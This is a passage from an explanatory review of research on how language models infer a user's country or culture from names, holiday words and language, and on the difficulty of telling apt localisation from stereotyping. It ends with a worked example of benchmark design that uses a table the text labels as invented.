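The researchers then let the models reason in writing before they answered, which improved their choice of units. Explicitly telling the models to infer the user's background first improved it further. The best reasoning model of each family then chose units at least as accurately as it identified the user's country. Accuracy on units can be higher because a model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a Portuguese one will still choose Celsius.

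The instruction contains no facts about any country, so if it improves the answers, the models must already have had the relevant information about units and been able to infer the country, but failed to combine the two. This failure is the fourth cause in the table about Kojo.

Smaller models benefited less from the instruction. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for passages that used the inferred country to justify the answer. With the instruction, they found such a passage in 97% of cases for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For the Gemma models, the figures were 93% for the largest and 3% for the smallest. The search relied on linking words such as "so" and "therefore", so it missed some connections. A check of ten Qwen cases that had fallen just short of the criterion found that nine linked the country to the unit without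 such a word.

The same instruction might not have helped with Bronya. Plenty of English text states that France uses Celsius, but much less describes how Ghanaian families spend Christmas, so a model could infer Ghana and still not know what to recommend. CAPRI also didn't include the largest models of 2026, many of which reason by default before they answer. The gap may be smaller for them.

### Defaults that belong to no single country

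When the models were given only the question and asked where the user was from, they most often replied that they couldn't tell. When they named a country, it was usually the United States. The larger Qwen model named it 94% of the time, but the smaller one did not name a country.

The models usually answered in metric units, whereas a model that assigned a 94% probability to the user being American and followed the formula would nearly always use Fahrenheit, feet and miles per hour. For prices, however, Gemini answered in dollars every time, and the others did much the same. The models' default unit therefore doesn't come from first assuming a country and then applying its conventions.

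How often each unit appears in text partly explains the models' preferences. A search of large text collections found "USD" 113 million times, about twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined. But the models preferred metric speed units even though about 70% of the speed units in the search were imperial. The American default that a test finds depends on the units it covers, ranging from none if it covers only temperatures to extreme if it covers only prices.

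CAPRI's remaining 1,320 conversations have no answer key. Their questions include whether a clock shows afternoon or evening and whether a basket holds "some" or "half" of the eggs. Miao and colleagues used them to see how much the answers change with the user's country. On one clock, Gemini switched from "evening" to "night" after the first cue for nine of the ten countries. A change shared by so many countries can't be an adaptation to a particular culture. To measure adaptation without a key, researchers therefore have to compare the answers for different countries with each other as well as with those for the neutral version.

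An implicit cue can change a model's answer even when stating the country does not. Gemini described the eggs as "some" both in the neutral conversation and for a user who said "I am from Brazil", but as "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba. Miao and colleagues suggest that the cues evoked Latin America in general rather than Brazil. This is one example, and the differences between individual countries are mostly within the margin of error.

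### The language of the question as a cue

The language of a question can indicate a setting without any name or holiday word. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how well it does so by varying whether the question was in English or a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali) and whether the prompt stated where the user lived. Most questions, such as which of two names is common "here", offered one American and one local option. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results.

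They calculate the explicit–implicit localization gap as

gap = (accuracy in English with the country stated) − (accuracy in the local language without it).

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points across the seven models. The largest was 68 points, on Bengali questions for Aya 8B, a model designed for many languages. Larger models had smaller gaps, which averaged 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version. All of the models date from 2024.

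The gap was also much smaller for some kinds of question than for others. These are the shares of suitable answers from Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the countries in the study:

| Questions | Country implied by language | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cities | 43% | 100% |
| Likely names | 61% | 91% |
| Questions written by a language model | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 86% |

The difference was only 11 points on the questions from CulturalBench, which are the closest to everyday customs. A question about a custom often contains other hints about the setting, whereas a question asking for "a likely city here" can't be answered without one. The gap for cities is therefore a poor guide to how often users would get the wrong advice about a wedding or a meal.

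English was also a weak cue. On these two-option questions, Gemma 2 9B gave answers suited to the United States 60% of the time when the prompt was in English and named no country, and 90% of the time when it said the user lived there. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that this is because people use English in so many places. English prompts therefore produced a much weaker American default here than in AMAMMERE or FORK.

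The definition of the gap has a weakness because the two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they state the country. A model that is weak in Bengali will do worse in Bengali even if it identifies the user's country correctly. To account for this, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares how performance changes from English to a local language on questions about the region and on questions that need no local knowledge. Suppose that switching to Bengali lowers a model's score by 20 points on the general questions and 5 on the regional ones. Its weaker Bengali would explain a drop of 20, so the language must have helped by about 15 points on the regional questions. The paper uses estimates of ability instead of raw scores because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

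*The Masked Advantage* attributes the remaining difference to knowledge that a model stores or retrieves more easily in the local language. This is another reason not to treat language only as a cue to the setting. A question in Bengali may indicate where the user lives, but it may also make facts about Bangladesh easier for the model to recall, and a score does not separate the two effects.

Veselovsky and colleagues also placed a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, before the question. This sharply reduced the gap for every model and language. In CAPRI, by contrast, one cue was enough for models to identify the country but not to correct the units. The answer format may explain the difference. Veselovsky and colleagues offered one American and one local option, so the local word only had to make the American option look less suitable. CAPRI offered no options,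 so models had to recall the right unit themselves.

To find out where in the model a setting takes effect, the researchers copied Gemma's internal state from one prompt into its processing of another. Stating the country and changing the language affected the answer at about the same stage, but changing the language had a weaker effect. They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and added it to the internal state while the model answered prompts without the sentence. The share of suitable answers rose from 43% to 80% for cities and from 61% to 74% for names. A difference calculated from the questions about names also improved answers to the other questions, so it can't consist only of facts about names. Adding the difference seems to raise P(*B* | *X*), the model's confidence in the local setting,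 and leave its knowledge unchanged.

When the models wrote short stories, the stories were more similar to one another if the prompt stated the country, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical. The adjustment to the internal state produced more varied stories. A developer who adds the user's country to every prompt may therefore get more accurate facts but also more clichés in longer answers.

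Newer models seem better at inferring the setting from the language, but their answers don't always reflect it. Miao and colleagues translated CAPRI's conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model then rarely misidentified the user's country. It still gave 29% of its prices in dollars when the conversation contained only the question, and 5% when it also contained two cues.

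Most widely spoken languages are used in several countries, so a question's language alone can't identify a single country. A Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number needs 911 in Mexico but 112 in Spain. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models' answers in Spanish fitted Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than expected, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. Across all the languages spoken in several countries, a country's share of the answers was correlated with the logarithm of its population (0.64). As with the American default in English, a model gets the most answers right by assuming the largest country, but it will then be wrong for nearly everyone in Honduras whenever the correct answer there is different.

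A model can handle an unclear setting by listing several answers, and models trained to follow instructions did this more than the versions without that training. Their answers were also spread more evenly among the countries that share a language. However, they included the US answer more often, and this increase tended to be largest in the models whose lists grew the most.

Clarifying a question can't supply a fact that a model never learned, so the errors that remain can show what the model doesn't know. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) rewrote vague Korean questions about pictures to state what the users had left out. The share of errors due to missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0%. For example, models took orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know them as sandbags for winter snow. The rise doesn't mean that the models made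 more cultural mistakes, since the share would increase by the same amount if the rewriting removed a third of all errors and none of those were cultural.

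## Whether names and holiday words are valid markers of a setting

If a model puts a Christmas tree in Kojo's living room, it may have failed to infer that the setting is Ghana, but the answer key may also be wrong about Kojo. The key depends on inferring from his name and the word "Bronya" that he is in Ghana, and then inferring from the country how he spends Christmas. AMAMMERE's volunteers voted only on the customs and knew which country they were answering for, so their agreement isn't evidence that a reader would place Kojo in Ghana.

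Uncertainty about where a person lives compounds uncertainty about whether they follow the local custom. If 80% of the people with a certain name live in a place, and 75% of those follow its custom, the answer marked correct fits 60% of the people with that name, plus any who live elsewhere but follow the custom. A vote among local people can only reveal the 75%.

### From a name to a place

Akan families give the name Kojo to boys born on a Monday. A man called Kojo may have grown up in New Jersey with Ghanaian parents and a Christmas tree every year. His name is evidence about the people who chose it. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, a review of how language researchers use names, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) repeat a rule from the 1980s that inferences from names apply to "the givers of these names, not to their bearers". The rule allows conclusions only about groups of name-givers,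 such as a generation or a social class.

A name like James or Emmanuel doesn't rule out a Ghanaian setting either, because plenty of people in Accra have those names. Gautam and colleagues point out that religious names occur all over the world, that colonial powers forced Western names on Indigenous people, and that many Chinese speakers use a Western name at work. A test that uses only distinctive Ghanaian names leaves out Ghanaians with other names, so it shows only how a model treats those who are easiest to recognise.

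Other names are used in several countries. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany. Maria is common in Mexico, Italy, Brazil and the United States, so if a question relies on "Maria" to indicate Portugal, most readers couldn't work out the keyed answer.

Finding out how often such inferences are wrong requires asking the people concerned. One study that Gautam and colleagues cite checked software that guesses gender and race from names against the answers of nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles. The overall error rate ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. Software that guessed race was wrong for 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Most respondents lived in the United States, so the figures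 don't carry over to nationality or to other countries. They suggest that a name cue can work well for one group and badly for another, in which case a low score for a country may reflect how poorly its names work as cues.

### What else a name gives away

Names also carry information about class, age, religion and gender. Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class, and names in southern India often indicate caste. Most societies give boys and girls different names, but a name's association with one gender can change over the decades. Some names also suggest a person's age because names go in and out of fashion.

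Replacing "Kojo" with "Brad" in a question may change more than the country. If the question is about savings, a model might respond to how rich the person sounds. If it is about Christmas, a Ghanaian called Ibrahim is probably a Muslim, like about a fifth of Ghanaians, and may not celebrate it. When a model's answer changes between two names from the same country, the country can't be the reason, but a test with only one name per country can't detect such changes.

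### From a place to a custom

Knowing the country isn't always enough to identify the custom. At Diwali, many Hindus in northern India celebrate the return of the god Rama, Sikhs remember the release of their sixth guru from prison, and many Bengali Hindus worship the goddess Kali. The question "Which deity does Priya's family worship at Diwali?" has no single correct answer even with "in India" added, because it also needs to specify the family's region and faith.

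Some families don't keep the holiday, such as Jehovah's Witnesses in Ghana, who don't celebrate Christmas. The Bronya question avoids this problem by saying that Kojo wants to make the day special. A question that gave only his name and the date would still have it. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of health advice, is based on the observation that people selectively follow, question or reject the norms of their group. It therefore defines its simulated users by how strongly they hold particular values, which show in the conversation.

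### Holiday words as giveaways and as vocabulary

A holiday word can make a question too easy. Suppose the question is what Shirin's family puts on the table for Nowruz, the Iranian new year, and one option is *haft-sin*, an arrangement of seven symbolic items. Almost any article about Nowruz mentions *haft-sin*, so a model can answer by linking the two words, without inferring where Shirin lives or knowing what the arrangement looks like.

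A rare word causes the opposite problem, because the item may then test vocabulary instead of cultural knowledge. "Bronya" seldom occurs in English text, so a model may fail to interpret it and get the question wrong, even if it can describe how Ghanaians spend Christmas.

Two extra versions of an item can help distinguish these problems. The first shows the model only the holiday word and the options. If the model picks the correct answer, associating the word with that answer is enough. The second replaces the word with plain English and states the country, as in "Christmas in Ghana". If a model fails the original but gets this version right, it probably didn't know the word or didn't connect it with Ghana. Global PIQA labels every question about a particular holiday as culturally specific, so its label doesn't show whether an item has either problem.

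It is also debatable whether such cues are implicit. *CCBENCH* argues that the cues in most studies are "effectively explicit" because the researchers disclose demographic features to the model. How explicit a cue is can also depend on the model. "Bronya" identifies Ghana almost as clearly as "in Ghana" does if the model has learned the word, but otherwise it doesn't identify the setting at all.

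Leiter and colleagues, who trained models to find cultural errors, defined a text as culture-related if annotators could infer which group it was about, even if it was a question about mathematics. This rule is practical for collecting texts, but a question can clearly be about one group without its answer depending on that group.

### How names change models' suggestions

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much models rely on a name. From a dataset of Facebook users, they took the 30 most popular first names for each of 30 countries, half men's and half women's. Each prompt contained "My name is" and one of the 900 names, a request for help, and an open question about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. All the questions were in English and suited any country. The main results cover four open models: Aya, DeepSeek, Llama and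 Mistral-Nemo.

Another language model then judged whether each reply favoured a particular country, either by saying so or by mostly suggesting things from there. A reply with suggestions from several cultures counted as unbiased. The researchers also asked the questions without a name and calculated

name effect = (share of replies favouring the country with the name) − (share without it).

Across the 30 countries, names raised the average share from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The increase was much larger, 20 to 35 percentage points, for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States. Names from Switzerland, Canada and Sweden sometimes made suggestions from those countries rarer than when no name was given.

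The judge matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 300 replies. Its 9% error rate is larger than many of the effects, so small differences between countries are weak evidence of real differences, though the large effects for Japan and Korea are more reliable.

Pawar and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that questions containing the word "tradition" produced a disproportionate share of the biased replies when a name was present, but very few without one. Benchmark questions about a wedding or a holiday often combine a name with such a word, so the effect of the name may depend on the rest of the wording.

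Names that several countries share show how the models divided their suggestions:

| Name | Bias towards each country |
|---|---|
| James | US 12.2%, UK 5.5%, Ireland 3.4%, Canada 0.6% |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, US 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

The researchers also asked the models directly where each name came from, once allowing several countries and once allowing only one. They call it "flattening" when a model lists the right country but picks another as its single guess. This happened for 92.5% of the Canadian names, 55% of the Brazilian and British names, and 20% of the Italian names.

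Pawar and colleagues consider this a way in which models erase less dominant cultures. But if a model has to pick one country for James, the United States is the best guess, because far more people have that name there than in Canada. The 92.5% therefore mostly reflects the names Canadians have. Test-makers can use a first name as a cue for Italy, but it is nearly useless for Canada.

These results concern users' names, whereas Kojo is a character in a question. A model could reasonably treat the two differently, because a test-writer probably had a reason for naming the character Kojo, while a user's name wasn't chosen to fit the question.

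### Inference or stereotype

Suppose a user called Kojo asks for Christmas ideas, and the model suggests only Ghanaian food and games. A model would score well on AMAMMERE for inferring from the name that the setting is Ghanaian. Pawar and colleagues would count the reply as biased because it presumes a culture. Training a model to do better on one of these measures may make it do worse on the other.

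There is a good case for using the name, since it is evidence of the setting and a helpful person would take it into account. Pawar and colleagues accept that suggesting sushi to a user named Takashi can be welcome when it matches what he expects. A model with an American default will give Kojo American advice if it ignores the name, so ignoring it isn't neutral. Users whose customs differ most from the default lose the most from this.

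The case against using these markers is that the model will be wrong about many people, mainly migrants, their children and people from mixed families, who may feel insulted when they are repeatedly treated as foreign. Gautam and colleagues find it acceptable to study what models associate with names, and only marginally acceptable to draw conclusions from invented people with typical names. They reject any inference of a real person's identity from a name. They also distinguish between describing the associations that people or models have and prescribing them. An answer key prescribes associations, because a model loses points for not making them.

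Using Kojo's name as a cue to the setting could affect real users, even though Kojo is fictional and can't be offended. Developers use benchmarks to decide what to improve, and a model that learns to act on a character's name may also act on a user's name.

The conflict is sharpest in multiple-choice tests, where the model must pick one answer. A free reply can include Ghanaian ideas alongside others, or state its assumption so that Kojo can correct it. Pawar and colleagues count a reply that draws on several cultures as unbiased, so a model could choose the Ghanaian option when forced to choose, offer a range when it isn't, and do well on both measures. Miao and colleagues avoid most of the problem in CAPRI by testing units of measurement, because wrongly guessing that someone uses Celsius is inconvenient but doesn't stereotype their family life.

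Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The texts were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" than when it stated the group outright, as in "a Hispanic woman".

### Different cues for the same group

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether names, dialects and explicit labels are interchangeable. If they were, researchers could use whichever was most convenient. Both studies cover demographic groups in general, such as women, older people or Black Americans, and neither covers customs or countries. In most of their tasks, the answer should also be the same for every group, whereas on a cultural test it should change.

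In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They indicated the user's race or gender through a name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also used dialect to indicate race. For each cue, they compared the answers with those to the same prompts without a cue.

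Different lists of names for the same group had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. That figure comes from averages over 50 names per group, so a single name might not have the same effect. The effects of names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49.

The choice of cue could reverse the result. In eight of the study's nine combinations of task and model, Black users appeared to get better outcomes with at least one cue and worse outcomes with another, and the same was true of gender. A researcher using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time.

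One reason is that models often don't recognise the group. These are the shares of prompts with a cue for a Black user in which the model, when asked, said the user was Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | below 2% | below 2% |

Names probably reveal a country more reliably than they reveal race within the United States, since the models in CAPRI identified the country about 80% of the time from one cue. But a change in a model's answers after a cue does not prove that the model inferred the setting. OLMo 2, the third model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected those of the other models.

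Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven models. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or in the user's message. The other two were previous conversations, one written by a person and one by a language model. For each cue, the researchers looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. They found significant differences in one comparison with a name in the system prompt, nine with a conversation written by a person, and 20 with an explicit statement in the user's message.

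Weeber and colleagues nevertheless found that answers under the different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations are much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found, but they are between the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that each cue caused. Answers are bound to be similar across cues, because a question with an obvious answer gets that answer under any cue. A cultural benchmark is meant to test whether answers change with the setting, so the correlation between changes is the relevant one.

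### Cultural conditioning or placebo

Any added detail can change a model's answer, so *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compared cultural cues with others that served as placebos. Four kinds of cue should indicate a culture (country, name, food and words for relatives), and five shouldn't, or should only weakly (disease, hobby, programming language, favourite planet and house number). The researchers added 30 cues of each kind, in five wordings, to 50 questions from each of four datasets, two about culture and two on science and general morality.

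If a model responded to the cultural meaning of the cues, its answers should have changed most when a cultural cue accompanied a cultural question. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the irrelevant cues as with the cultural ones. On 50 science questions, where culture should make no difference, mentioning India changed seven of Llama 3's answers and mentioning biryani changed 14.

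These models are now old, and three of the four were weak even then, so the result is little evidence about current ones. The study also had flaws. It used one name per country, and Germany's was Chiara, which is better known as an Italian name. Its kinship term for Japan was "Qi", the Mandarin word for wife. Mukherjee and colleagues report that some of the supposedly neutral questions turned out to be culturally sensitive, so not all the variation on them was noise.

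The measure also recorded only how much the answers varied between cues, not whether they moved towards the right answer for each culture. A benchmark with a separate answer key for each setting can check this, because random changes shouldn't consistently favour the Ghanaian key when the names are Ghanaian.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that demographic details changed GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of texts more systematically than irrelevant details did, although some irrelevant details caused larger shifts. The size of a shift is therefore a poor way to tell whether a demographic detail or an irrelevant one caused it.

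A recent audit with better controls, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), used two names per group and measured how much the models' answers varied when nothing about the patient changed. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study could not rule out sizeable differences in some opioid decisions, but without these controls it would have been easy to mistake some chance differences for bias.

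### Writing an item with controls

The question about saving coins, for which AMAMMERE already has tested keys, can serve as an example. The options are a *susu* box, a piggy bank, an *asanka* and a wishing well. A test-maker could proceed as follows:

1. Write an unspecified version, versions with an implicit cue, and a version with an explicit marker for each country. Keep the rest of the wording and the options the same.
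2. Use at least five names per setting, varied by gender, age, religion and class. With five names, one odd name can shift the average for an item by at most 20 percentage points.
3. Add control names. Some should be invented, and others should come from countries that have no connection with the *susu* box, such as Japan or Norway.
4. Show the stems without options to readers from Ghana, the United States and other countries, and ask where the person probably lives. Mix in stems about other places. Otherwise Ghanaian readers may simply answer "Ghana" every time, much as the Israeli participants in CAPRI seem to have used Israeli units whatever the cue.
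5. Score a version as right or wrong only if most readers infer the same setting, for example at least 75%. For the rest, report how often the model chooses each option.
6. Run each prompt several times to see how much the answers vary by chance, and report the results separately for each cue.

A version in which the name and the stated place point to different countries is also useful, because it shows which of them the model follows. Here are the stems, with invented results for a set of similar items:

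| Version | Stem | Chooses the Ghanaian key |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | Someone is saving coins at home. Where do they put them? | 20% |
| Invented name | Velto is saving coins at home. Where does he put them? | 20% |
| Name from a third country | Hiroshi is saving coins at home. Where does he put them? | 40% |
| Ghanaian name | Kojo is saving coins at home. Where does he put them? | 50% |
| Local word | Someone is saving pesewas at home. Where do they put them? | 75% |
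| Explicit marker (Ghana) | Someone in Ghana is saving coins at home. Where do they put them? | 80% |
| Explicit marker (US) | Someone in the United States is saving coins at home. Where do they put them? | 10% |
| Name and place in conflict | Kojo grew up in New Jersey and is saving coins at home there. Where does he put them? | 45% |

A Ghanaian name seems to raise the share by 30 points compared with the unspecified version. But a Japanese name raises it by 20, although Japan has no connection to *susu* boxes. The model has apparently learned to avoid the American answer when a name sounds foreign, and only the remaining 10 points suggest that it associates the name with Ghana. The invented name has no effect, so merely adding a name doesn't explain the increases.

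The model usually answers with the Ghanaian custom when the question includes an explicit marker for Ghana, but a Ghanaian name alone has little effect on its answers. Averaging the two scores gives 65%, which hides this difference and looks like patchy knowledge of Ghana.

The New Jersey version needs a separate vote, ideally among Ghanaian Americans, since some families there may well keep a *susu* box. If most voters choose the piggy bank, a model that still picks the *susu* box 45% of the time is giving Kojo's name more weight than the details of his life in the question. Even someone who thinks models should use names as evidence should count that as stereotyping.
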